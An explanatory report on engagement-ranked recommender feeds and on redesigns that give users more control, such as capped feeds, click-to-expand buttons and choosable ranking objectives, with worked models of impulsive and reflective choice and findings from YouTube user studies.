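# Recommender system designs that give users more control: capped feeds, click-to-expand buttons and a choice of ranking

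## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what user control means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it doesn't need a query, so people see a list as soon as they open YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. Most large platforms order that list to increase engagement, which is measured by behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. Many users say they feel out of control when using these feeds. They stay longer than they meant to, or they come for a recipe and end up watching something else. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use software, have responded with redesigned feeds that show fewer suggestions, wait for a tap before showing more, or let users choose the goal of the ranking.

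### From candidates to a ranked list

The big platforms build their feeds in much the same way. No platform can score billions of posts each time someone opens the app, so a fast, rough filter first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that this filter need not be accurate, because it only picks items and doesn't order them. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and the rest from everywhere else. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes its "For You" feed this way in the notes to its published code, and Instagram's main feed also mixes the two.

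Next, machine-learning models predict how the user would respond to each candidate, such as by liking it, sharing it or watching it to the end. The predictions are based on past behaviour, roughly on how similar users treated similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of what they see, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The models do better in the aggregate, at finding items that will appeal to very many people or to a particular niche.

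Then comes the score that settles the order. Engineers at Meta, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula for Instagram's feed, which they call a value model:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

Each p is a prediction, such as the probability that this user likes this post. Each w is a weight, a number that fixes how much that kind of behaviour counts. (The live version also multiplies some groups of terms together, a complication that Chen and colleagues set aside.)

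Some old weights from Facebook show how much hangs on the w's. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare as worth 30 likes. In 2020, after the company had realised that viral posts were likelier to contain misinformation, it cut the figure to 1.5. Take two posts with invented probabilities, and ignore everything except likes and reshares:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score if a reshare counts 30 | Score if a reshare counts 1.5 |
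|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.0075 = 0.2075 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

The political post ranks first with the 2018 weight, but the photo does with the 2020 weight. The order changed because somebody at the company changed that one number, while the user and every prediction about them stayed the same.

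A recommender system's ranking objective is the quantity it is designed to maximize when it orders items. Platforms have changed their objectives before. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time.

Finally, the app shows the items in order of score, with some adjustments so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen, and records what the user does. Those records train the next round of predictions. Platforms rely on whatever behaviour they have the most data on. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed watches. Narayanan objects that such data capture automatic reactions. If a user spends time on a video that makes them angry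 and regrets it later, the system can train only on the time spent. The user's stated preference (what they would have asked for) may never enter the data.

Instagram sets the weights through live experiments, in which an optimisation procedure tries different settings on users and looks for those that raise a few core metrics. Chen and colleagues name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visits and retention. They also mention that engineers can add a new term to the value model within hours, and remove it as quickly, because the model is a formula and not machine-learned. The arithmetic of letting users set the objective therefore looks relatively easy, although the engineers tune all the weights jointly and a new term affects the other weights. Getting a prediction worth weighting is harder. If no term in the formula predicts what a user will be glad to have seen,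 no mix of weights on likes and watch time will reliably bring it up. Even a like is an imprecise signal. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer likes posts in general (1 would be perfect agreement), so a good part of it is habit.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Twitter published its weights in 2023, but separately from its code because it changed them too often to keep them there, as Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The predicted chance of negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", carried a high weight, so users who pressed that button could expect it to have an effect. When X released new code in January 2026, its documentation left out the exact values, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*.

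### Infinite scroll and autoplay

Ranking determines which item comes next, but whether one appears at all depends on the interface. Infinite scroll loads more items as the user nears the bottom of the screen, so the list has no end or natural stopping points. Autoplay starts a video without a tap, so the user doesn't need to choose one. YouTube plays the next video when the current one finishes, and TikTok plays each video when the user swipes to it. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) classes both infinite scroll and autoplay among the designs that capture attention to the user's detriment.

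A user who does nothing stops at the end of a page, but autoplay keeps them watching until they make the effort to stop. Monge Roffarello and De Luca built a browser extension for TikTok with two versions that make continuing take effort instead. The "load more" version interrupts the feed after a fixed number of videos until the user chooses to go on, and the "click-to-play" version keeps each video paused until the user starts it. Both add friction, a small effort or delay that a designer includes on purpose.

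Autoplay can also inflate watch time, because a video that starts by itself may add viewing time that the user didn't choose. Unless engineers correct for this, a system that ranks by expected watch time will treat that time as a sign of interest.

### Autonomy, agency, controls and satisfaction

"Control" and related terms have several meanings in this literature. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 HCI papers from 1990 to 2022 and found that authors often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably and seldom define either. The terms sometimes referred to the feeling of causing something, sometimes to real influence over a situation, and sometimes to the sense that an outcome fits one's values. A redesigned feed could plausibly improve one of these without changing the others, so it helps to define the terms.

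Autonomy is acting on aims and values that one endorses on reflection. It owes much of its standing in psychology to self-determination theory, an account of human motivation. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) relates well-being to three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what one does) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Autonomy does not require constant decision-making. Someone who decides after a long day to let TikTok run for half an hour, and would stand by that the next morning, acts autonomously while choosing almost nothing along the way. They probably do not act autonomously if they pick every video by hand until two in the morning and wish they had gone to bed.

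Sense of agency is a person's experience of being the one who starts their own actions. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) distinguish feelings of agency, the perception of control in the moment, from judgments of agency, the person's later conclusion about whether they or something else caused the action. They study judgments, which they measure by asking people how much in control they felt. They regard feeling in control as integral to autonomy, and cite research in which people with a low sense of control over their technology use also report more harm from it, such as missed social activities.

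The controls available to a user are a property of the software, consisting of the buttons and settings it offers and what they change. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses "control" to mean that users can select what they see, decide how far the system personalises it, and understand the process behind it. The paper reserves "agency" for control over the rest of one's life, as when a recommender helps somebody find a job. Satisfaction, the last of the four, is how pleased a user says they were with a session or a set of recommendations.

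People's experience of a control may not match what it does. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller effect. Stray and colleagues point to evidence that users can also fail to notice even large effects of controls that do work. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a setting may be easy to find and operate but still leave people unable to say what it did.

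Users also don't always prefer the design that makes them feel most in control. When Monge Roffarello and De Luca tested their TikTok changes on 20 people, click-to-play raised the sense of agency most, but participants preferred the gentler "load more" button. Some said they had opened the app to get absorbed. So a higher rating for control doesn't prove that users gained any control or that they will keep the feature switched on.

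### Changing the app or policing it

The most familiar tools for regaining control do not change the feed. The screen-time limits on iPhones and Android phones count minutes and interrupt the user when the allowance runs out, whether the app is a game or YouTube. Lukoff and colleagues call such tools external mechanisms. Internal mechanisms change the app itself, for instance by hiding its recommendations. On Facebook, an internal mechanism could limit the newsfeed to posts from close friends. The researchers argue for internal mechanisms because people's complaints tend to be specific. A user may want less of the newsfeed but not of the groups, or less scrolling at dinner but not on the bus, and a timer that blocks distracting videos also blocks tutorials. They treat the distinction as a spectrum, and some features are hard to place on it. YouTube's "take a break" reminder, for example,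 is part of the app but does not change what the app recommends.

Many of these tools are commitment devices, which people use to restrict their own later choices so that they keep to a goal. It is difficult to decide how strict the tools should be. Apple's Screen Time lets users tap past their limit, whereas the desktop program Freedom can block websites with no override. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier findings that stricter enforcement generally cuts screen time more but can frustrate people into abandoning the tool.

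Outsiders can build internal mechanisms without the platform's help, but mostly in the browser, where an extension can rewrite a page. The SwitchTube paper cites a review of 367 self-control tools in which about half of those in the Chrome store hid distracting features, while about 60% of those on Google Play blocked apps. This may be because phone apps are much harder to alter than web pages.

The internal redesigns fall into four types. A capped feed shows a small, fixed number of suggestions and then stops. A click-to-expand button shows more suggestions only when the user presses it. Switchable modes let the user move between versions of the same app. For example, Lukoff's group mocked up a toggle for YouTube search that switches between entertaining results and results that match the query. A choice of ranking objective lets the user change what the feed is optimised for, or switch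 to a non-personalised feed, such as one in date order.

Capped feeds and click-to-expand buttons change how much of the ranked list appears, and under what conditions, but not how the system scores items. A capped feed on an engagement-ranked platform therefore still shows the few items scored as most likely to hold the user's attention, and those items may make up a larger share of what the user sees. Only a new ranking objective changes which items score highest. A mode switch can change how the list is shown or how it is ranked, depending on what the designer puts in each mode.

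### Measuring the outcome

Researchers have three main instruments. Logs record minutes in the app, searches, videos started, and whether each video came from a search or a recommendation. They measure behaviour accurately but don't show whether the person wanted it. In the SwitchTube trial, participants used several versions of a YouTube viewer for a week each. They spent more time in the search-first version than in the recommendations-first one, but rated it higher for control. Judging the two designs by reduced screen time alone would have favoured the one that participants felt gave them less control.

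Companies also rely on logs when they run A/B tests, which give a change to a random subset of users and compare them with the rest. Narayanan points out that these tests detect an immediate bad experience far more easily than dissatisfaction that builds slowly. If a user concludes after six months that an app has done them no good, the platform cannot tell which of the many changes it made in that time was to blame. Long tests can also produce different results from short ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

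Researchers can use surveys to ask about regret, intentions and goals, which logs don't record, but the answers depend on memory and self-knowledge. People's estimates of their time on social media match their actual use only moderately well. In the TikTok study, sessions lasted 4 to 12 minutes, and participants using the ordinary feed overestimated the length by four and a half minutes on average. The researchers treated this error as an approximate measure of lost agency in the moment.

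Asking brief questions right after a session avoids some of the memory problem. Lukoff and colleagues showed participants three questions on their phones whenever they left SwitchTube after at least 30 seconds of use, unless they had already answered within the past hour. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how out of control or in control they had felt, how dissatisfied or satisfied they were, and how far the session had conflicted with or supported their personal goals. This last rating, called goal alignment, comes closest to autonomy in the reflective sense. The prompt disappeared after a minute, so the ratings come only from people willing to answer just after leaving the app, and they don't capture regret felt the next morning.

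Short questions are also crude measures of control. The SwitchTube team looked for validated scales brief enough to use and found none. Hsu and colleagues measured felt control with two statements, "I felt in control" and, scored in reverse, "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control". Answers to the two correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.66 for their two satisfaction statements, which suggests that people interpret questions about control differently. An 11-item scale like the one Monge Roffarello and De Luca used in their laboratory should be more reliable, but few people would fill one in every time they closed TikTok. To establish whether a setting worked, researchers have to compare what the feed showed with the setting on and off, because no rating can establish this.

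## Theory: why a cap or a button could serve users better than an endless feed

Platforms treat what people watch as a sign of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be unable to stop eating them and hope that somebody will move the bowl. The paper includes this uncertainty in a mathematical model of a feed, and assumes that the platform cares only about its users' benefit, not advertising money. The platform still goes wrong, because it can observe only how long people stay.

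### Two selves in one user

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user watches items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how good the items are and how likely the user is to get stuck watching.

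Four quantities settle what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has a use for another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

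On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those bring nothing and cost W each. So:

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. Here are some invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1 throughout:

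| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Hooks the impulsive self | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Hooks it slightly more | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Hooks it slightly more again | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same length, so a platform that counts only items watched can't tell them apart, although one is worth ten times as much to the user. The last two rows show what the paper calls going "cold turkey". Engagement rises as the feed gets more moreish, until the user gets no benefit from it and quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user zero benefit.

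People often enjoy the things that grab them, though, and if v rises along with p, moreishness is good for the user up to a point and harmful beyond it. The impulsive self also doesn't cause every mismatch between engagement and benefit. The paper's general theorem is that when the most engaging feed is not the most beneficial one, the engaging feed is either more moreish or keeps the reflective self interested for longer with items of lower value. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. A button would probably do little about that, since the viewer still needs the next instalment.

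Engagement is a decent guide for some feeds. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available. Kleinberg and colleagues liken such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

This simple model assumes that items are independent draws from the same pool, the feed doesn't adapt during a session, and nobody forms habits. It also counts only the reflective self's gains as benefit. The authors state openly that this is a stipulation, and the mathematics can't justify it.

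### Where a break or a shorter list comes in

In the model, a suggested break is an item with low value and low moreishness that lets the reflective self decide whether to continue. Someone who is still interested carries on, slightly annoyed, while someone who was only hooked has a chance to leave. Breaks therefore have a large effect on a very moreish feed and little effect on one that is barely moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it makes the reflective self less likely to get that decision.

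A click-to-expand button should work like a break, except that the user has to act to continue. Suppose a button followed every item in the third feed of the table, always activated the reflective self and took no effort to press. The three unwanted items would disappear and the benefit would rise from 1 back to 4, though real buttons will achieve less than this.

Kleinberg and colleagues also work out how many suggestions to show at once, as when YouTube displays thumbnails after a video with autoplay off. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is another chance to hook it. If each has a 10% chance, three have a 27% chance between them and twenty have an 88% chance. But a longer list also gives the reflective self something better to pick. In the paper's calculations, the best number for the user tends to be lower than the number that maximises engagement, which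 is an argument for capping the list. However, the paper also constructs a case where a longer list leaves users better off and watching less, because people who are wary of getting sucked in become pickier about what they will stay for.

The paper suggests that a platform could find out whether its feed needs a cap or a button by asking people how they feel after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length for a while and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the platform might want to help people stop.

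*Engagement Maximization* (2022) models a single rational user, with no impulsive self, who wants information for a decision. The platform chooses what information to supply to hold the user's attention for as long as possible, and the user can leave at any moment. Even so, the user ends up no better off than if they had decided without the platform. This user already stops at the best time given what is on offer, so they presumably need a different ranking objective rather than an extra chance to stop.

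### A worked example

A small calculation shows what a button can gain and what it can lose. Suppose the items in a session are worth 5, 3 and 1, and then −1 each, after subtracting what else the user could be doing. After every item the user continues with probability 0.9. (The figures are invented, and the single probability stands in for both selves.)

The user always sees the first item, sees the second with probability 0.9 and sees the third with probability 0.81. Those three items contribute 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51. The user reaches the fourth item with probability 0.729 and then watches an average of ten items, including the fourth, so the expected loss is 7.29. The session is therefore worth an expected 1.22 over an average of 10 items, and most of the time goes on items the user would have been better off without.

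If a button follows item three and users who get that far press it with probability 0.3, the chance of reaching the fourth item drops to 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.243 and the expected loss drops to 2.43. The expected value rises to 6.08, and users see 5.14 items on average. A feed capped at three items would do better still.

But take someone who has sat down to relax, for whom every item is worth 1:

| Session | Endless feed | Button after item three | Cap at three items |
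|---|---|---|---|
| Items worth 5, 3, 1, then −1 each | 1.22 | 6.08 | 8.51 |
| Every item worth 1 | 10 | 5.14 | 2.71 |

The same button now removes nearly half the session's value, and the cap removes almost three quarters. With these numbers, the button's gain in the first session and its loss in the second are both 4.86. If people press equally often in both, the button helps on average only when more than half of all sessions are like the first.

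The button looks much better if people who want to relax press it more often. If they press it with probability 0.7 while the others stay at 0.3, a relaxing session is worth 8.38, and the button is a net benefit as long as more than a quarter of sessions are the kind that go bad. If they press it with probability 0.9, they lose nothing.

A button can help users even if the designer misjudges when the feed stops being worthwhile. In the session that goes bad, a button after the first item gives 3.74 and a button after the fifth gives 5.16, both well above the endless feed.

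The case for the button depends on a press reflecting people's considered wishes better than a scroll does. This is plausible because a pause gives the reflective self a chance to decide. But a person who presses "show more" forty times a day may soon do it as automatically as scrolling, and then the 0.3 drifts back toward 0.9 and the benefit disappears. If the button sits next to a row of tempting thumbnails, people may press it without reflecting at all. And some people will fail to press it for reasons unrelated to their considered wishes, such as not noticing it.

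If a press does carry better information than a scroll, the ranking could learn from it too. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to an algorithm that infers what kind of user it is serving. One of the examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a certain singer, whose songs are distracting and keep them listening for longer. To steer the algorithm, the reflective self has to turn down some of the singer's songs, and so give up pleasure now for better suggestions later. When other listeners' tastes push the algorithm toward the singer, this is worth doing only for a user who looks far enough ahead:

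horizon needed > value of calm song / (value of calm song − value of singer's song)

If calm songs are worth 10 and the singer's are worth 8, the user must plan more than five recommendations ahead. Users who don't plan that far give in, and the algorithm in effect trains them. Shirali then adds a small button that has no direct benefit and takes a little effort to press, which makes pressing it a credible sign of disinterest. The user can now send that signal without refusing the music altogether. If the effort of pressing subtracts 1 from the user's benefit and the singer's songs hold the user for twice as long, the horizon needed falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. Pressing Shirali's button means "less of this", whereas pressing a click-to-expand button means "more", so the result supports the general idea that small efforts are informative but doesn't directly show that a "show more"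 button would improve recommendations.

### Commitment devices, and the trouble with an easy switch

A person who knows about their impulsive self can try to restrain it with a commitment device, as people do when they cut up their credit cards or buy junk food in small packets. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) distinguish hard commitments from soft ones. A hard commitment, such as a savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit, has a real penalty for failure. A soft commitment, such as their example of a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", has only a psychological penalty.

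Their definition of a commitment device depends as much on the motive as on the terms. A capped feed therefore counts if somebody switches it on to get to bed earlier, but not if YouTube sets the same cap for everyone.

Many people want such devices. Lukoff and colleagues cite research in which people reported giving in to media temptations 76% of the time, compared with about 30% for smoking and for alcohol. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom got a tool for setting their own daily limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Although the tool was optional, 89% of them used it, and on average they would have paid $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. The researchers had guided them through setting limits that matched their own stated ideal, and think the tool would have had a smaller effect on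 people who adopted it without this help.

Any limit that participants set in that tool took effect the next day, and they usually couldn't override it on the spot. A toggle between a focused and an exploratory version of an app has no such protection. Bryan and colleagues' example of a runner, Rachel, shows why the toggle could fail. Before a ten-mile run, Rachel promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Halfway round, she will keep running only if the benefit of running plus the $1,000 she avoids losing exceeds the pain. Without the $1,000, the promise would not affect her decision. Similarly, if users can easily flip back to the tempting mode, they will do so in exactly the situations the switch was meant for. Lukoff and colleagues contrast this with dark mode on Google Maps, where nobody minds an easy switch because nobody is tempted by light mode. They also cite HabitLab, a research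 tool that offered interventions of varying difficulty, whose users tended to start with the hard ones and slide toward the easier ones.

The two-selves model gives more reason than Rachel's arithmetic to expect the switch to work. In that model, the impulsive self reacts to what is on the screen without weighing pros and cons, so a mode that hides the recommendations removes what it reacts to. A user who has to look for the toggle has probably begun to think about the decision. Switching back may also feel bad, because it means admitting that one has given up on the plan. Bryan and colleagues note that economists have little satisfactory theory of soft commitments, even though people seem to use them more than hard ones. Theory therefore leaves open whether an easy switch works. Participants in the SwitchTube trial generally reported more control, satisfaction and goal alignment when they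 could switch, which is some evidence that it can.

### The objection that people are already choosing

Many people will find all this presumptuous. Nobody makes them scroll. The objection combines a claim about evidence with a claim about ethics, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. What people do when they are free to do otherwise is the best evidence of what they want.
2. People are free to stop scrolling, so those who carry on want to see more.
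3. A cap or a button makes it harder for them to see more.
4. To make it harder for competent adults to get what they want, for their own good, is paternalistic.
5. Paternalism toward competent adults is wrong.

Therefore caps and buttons are wrong, at least for adults.

The first premise is what economists call revealed preference. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen to argue against relying on it. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feels ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies this to someone who stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. They may want more such videos, think them a waste of time, or not have been watching at all because their spouse had started talking, and the log is the same in every case. Brown also doubts that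 looking at a flashy video for a few seconds counts as a decision, which is a problem for premise 2 as well.

Revealed preference can also be an argument for limits, because people who set limits on their apps are making a choice too. Bryan and colleagues describe a school of economists who refuse to call any choice a mistake. On that view, Rachel is right both to sign the contract and to act as she does later, and since she signed first, the contract makes her better off. A strict believer in premise 1 should therefore not object to the 89% who limited their own apps.

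None of this proves that the reflective self is right. Bryan and colleagues point out that Rachel may have forgotten at the starting line how much running hurts, and that she has better information about it at mile six. Likewise, a person who vows on Sunday to give up evening TikTok doesn't know what sort of day Tuesday will be. When the two selves choose differently, their choices alone can't show which one to believe. Asking people doesn't fully settle it either. Brown, who sides with the desires people endorse on reflection, accepts that people form some preferences only when asked, so a prompt such as "Do you want to keep watching?" may partly create the wish it is meant to uncover. Premise 1 is therefore reasonable only as a warning against assuming that everyone *really* wants to scroll less.

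Premise 3 matters even though a button takes only a tap. In the worked example, relaxing users who don't press it lose half of what they came for. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of interventions against endless scrolling on short-video apps, notes that friction reduces screen time but often reduces users' agency too. It examines friction that starts gently and gets harder to ignore the longer someone scrolls. That would suit sessions that get worse as they go on, but it would still bother someone who is happily watching their fortieth video.

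The ethical premises depend on who sets the limit. When users set their own, premise 4 hardly applies, because they have agreed to restrict themselves. They can still make a bad bargain. If the $1,000 isn't enough to keep Rachel running, she walks and loses the money too. This risk is a reason to offer mild limits as well as strict ones, and to let users change their choice after some delay.

Defaults that users can undo are harder to judge because nobody asked for them, though nobody asked for infinite scroll or autoplay either. A feed has to do something when the user reaches the bottom of the screen, and whatever it does will favour some people over others, so it makes sense to compare the mistakes each default causes and how easily people can correct them. A person who dislikes a button can turn it off once, provided that the setting is easy to find and stays off, but a person hooked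 on an endless feed is, by assumption, poorly placed to go looking for settings. Relying on volunteers would miss people who don't recognise their self-control problems, and *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper on the app-limit experiment, suggests that people are partly unaware of theirs. A default also produces evidence about the disputed premise. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if many users leave right after a break appears, the content was probably moreish. If nearly everyone carries on, the objector has a point, unless people are carrying on by reflex.

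The objection still largely holds for limits that a platform or a government imposes with no way out, because people differ too much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of their participants' social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, but the figure is under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A fixed cap strict enough to help the second group would take a good deal from the first. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value that people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. A badly designed limit could therefore easily cost users more than overuse does.

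Defenders of imposed limits need a further reason. One could be that a person's overuse may draw in their friends and harm them too. Another could be that children aren't the competent adults of premise 5. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a user asks for dieting videos, but the recommender system can infer that the user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with eating disorders. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the request, and leave the question open.

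## What users say they want: surveys and design sessions

Whether a cap or a button would help depends on what people want from a session, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. In 2021 Lukoff and colleagues asked users about YouTube's phone app in two linked studies. They first surveyed users about which features made them feel in or out of control, then ran design sessions in which users sketched their own changes and judged the researchers' mockups. The mockups included the capped feed, the click-to-expand button and the fun-versus-relevant toggle.

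### The features people blame

The survey covered 120 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week, and their median use was 101 minutes a day. Each person named three things about the app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time and three that made them feel least in control, for a total of 720 answers. The researchers discarded 112 that had no real content and 141 that weren't about a feature of the app, which left 467.

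Nine features came up at least 15 times:

| Feature | Answers | Share saying "less in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Ads | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Play controls, such as pause | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

Recommendations drew 27% of the usable answers, more than twice as many as any other feature. They drew an even larger share of the complaints, about 99 out of 246, or 40%.

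Everyone had to give three answers of each kind, so the total would have split about evenly even if all 120 people had felt perfectly in control. These percentages therefore let us compare features with each other, but they can't show how much control YouTube users feel they have. Some are also based on few answers, such as the 87% for autoplay, which is 28 out of 32.

No respondents complained about playlists, although a YouTube playlist, like autoplay, plays one video after another without a tap. This is probably because the user chose the videos and the list ends. Lukoff and colleagues place features on a "spectrum of consent". Pressing pause is active consent to what the app does, and subscribing to a channel is standing consent, but autoplay acts without either. Respondents also liked features that helped them plan. Some called the end of a playlist a good place to stop, and the Watch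 Later list let them put off a tempting video without losing it.

More accurate predictions wouldn't remove the complaints about recommendations. All 42 answers about irrelevant suggestions were "less in control", because people had to scroll past videos they had already seen or didn't care about. But the 45 answers about relevant suggestions were split almost evenly, with 53% "less in control". Some people were pleased that YouTube's suggestions matched their tastes. Others found the suggestions too good, and described one documentary leading to another, or church videos they kept watching at night.

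The other 41 answers about recommendations concerned settings, and 81% of them were complaints. People wanted to choose how many suggestions they saw, where on the screen these appeared and what they were about. A cap addresses only the number of suggestions. A few respondents valued the "Not interested" button, and one said it could hide videos that were tempting but not educational. To do this, the person had to tell YouTube they weren't interested in videos that tempted them, much as the music listener in Shirali's model turns down songs by a favourite singer.

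Among the discarded answers, 28 credited people's own willpower for keeping them in control, but only one blamed a lack of willpower for losing it. Lukoff and colleagues suspect a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. If they are right, the survey probably overstates the app's role in people losing control.

### Three suggestions and a "show more" button

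For the second study the researchers came up with 67 ideas, narrowed them down to seven mockups, and published results for the four that changed an existing feature of YouTube. (The other three were a timer and two goal-setting tools, which could work in any app.) They drew each mockup in three versions, which they expected to give users low, medium and high control:

| Feature | Low control | Medium control | High control |
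|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on the home screen | Unlimited | Three, then a "show more" button | None |
| Search results | "Fun" results | A toggle between "fun" and "relevant" | "Relevant" results |
| Autoplay | Plays the next suggestion | Shows the next suggestion but doesn't play it | No next suggestion |
| Watch Later button | None | Small | Large |

The capped feed and the click-to-expand button therefore appeared only together, in the middle version of the home screen. Nobody saw three suggestions with no way to get more, or a long list broken up by a button every so often, so it's impossible to tell from the sessions whether people were responding to the small number of suggestions, the button or the combination.

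The toggle applied only to search, and its example query was "How to cook a turkey". Lukoff and colleagues list some of the search results in their later paper on SwitchTube. The fun results included "Cute Dog Cooks Thanksgiving Dinner", and the relevant ones included "Easy Roast Turkey for Beginners". The researchers had designed the fun results to be too engaging, and one participant expected to click on the cute video, waste a lot of time and feel out of control of what they had come for. The query favoured the relevant results, because someone who wants to cook a turkey is unlikely to prefer the dog video. The researchers acknowledge that participants might have responded differently to a search such as "Funny cat videos".

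Thirteen YouTube users in Seattle took part in individual sessions that typically lasted a little over an hour. Their median age was 29, and they watched about half as much YouTube as the survey respondents. Each participant first showed the researchers how they normally used the app. They then drew on paper copies of the home, search and player screens, once to give themselves more control and once to give themselves less. Finally, they ranked the three versions of each mockup by how much they would like to use them. The researchers laid out the versions in random order and didn't say which was meant to give the most control.

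Participants judged these designs without using them. They could give their opinion of three suggestions and a button, but they never had to decide whether to press the button during a real evening of viewing. Lukoff and colleagues report participants' reasons but not a count of their rankings, so the study doesn't establish which version was most popular.

In their drawings for more control, participants mostly made the user choose first. One drew a home screen with only a search bar. Another wanted YouTube to suggest six categories and let the user pick one. In their drawings for less control, participants covered the screen with suggestions, which in one drawing scrolled in every direction. They also removed information that helps people choose, such as view counts and descriptions. One compared this to Costco, a supermarket chain that has no signs, so shoppers looking for cookies have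 to walk down every aisle. The drawings for less control often offered more videos than the drawings for more control, so these participants didn't mean more options when they talked about control.

Sessions like these are better at improving familiar designs than at finding new ones. *Social Media Should Feel Like Minecraft, Not Instagram* (2025), a design study with young people, warns that participants who are asked to redesign social media tend to remix features they already know, such as a cleaner feed or better moderation. Lukoff's group tried to avoid this by handing out screens with no recommendations on them, but participants still mostly drew rearranged versions of YouTube.

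### Control depends on why people came

The main finding of the sessions is that people want different amounts of control at different times. Participants often had trouble choosing between the versions because their preference depended on why they had opened the app.

When participants had a specific intention, such as learning to solve a Rubik's Cube or finding the latest basketball highlight, they wanted more control than YouTube gave them. One participant removed the recommendations from their sketch because they would already know what they were looking for. Participants with a looser aim wanted to keep only some of the control. One wanted to browse videos about programming without following just any suggestion, and another wanted to watch a moderate number of videos while working or studying.

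When participants came to YouTube to unwind or explore, they wanted it to suggest what to watch. A home screen without suggestions would be a nuisance then, because they would have to think of something to search for. One participant said of that design, "I'm in control, but the problem is I'm spending more time."

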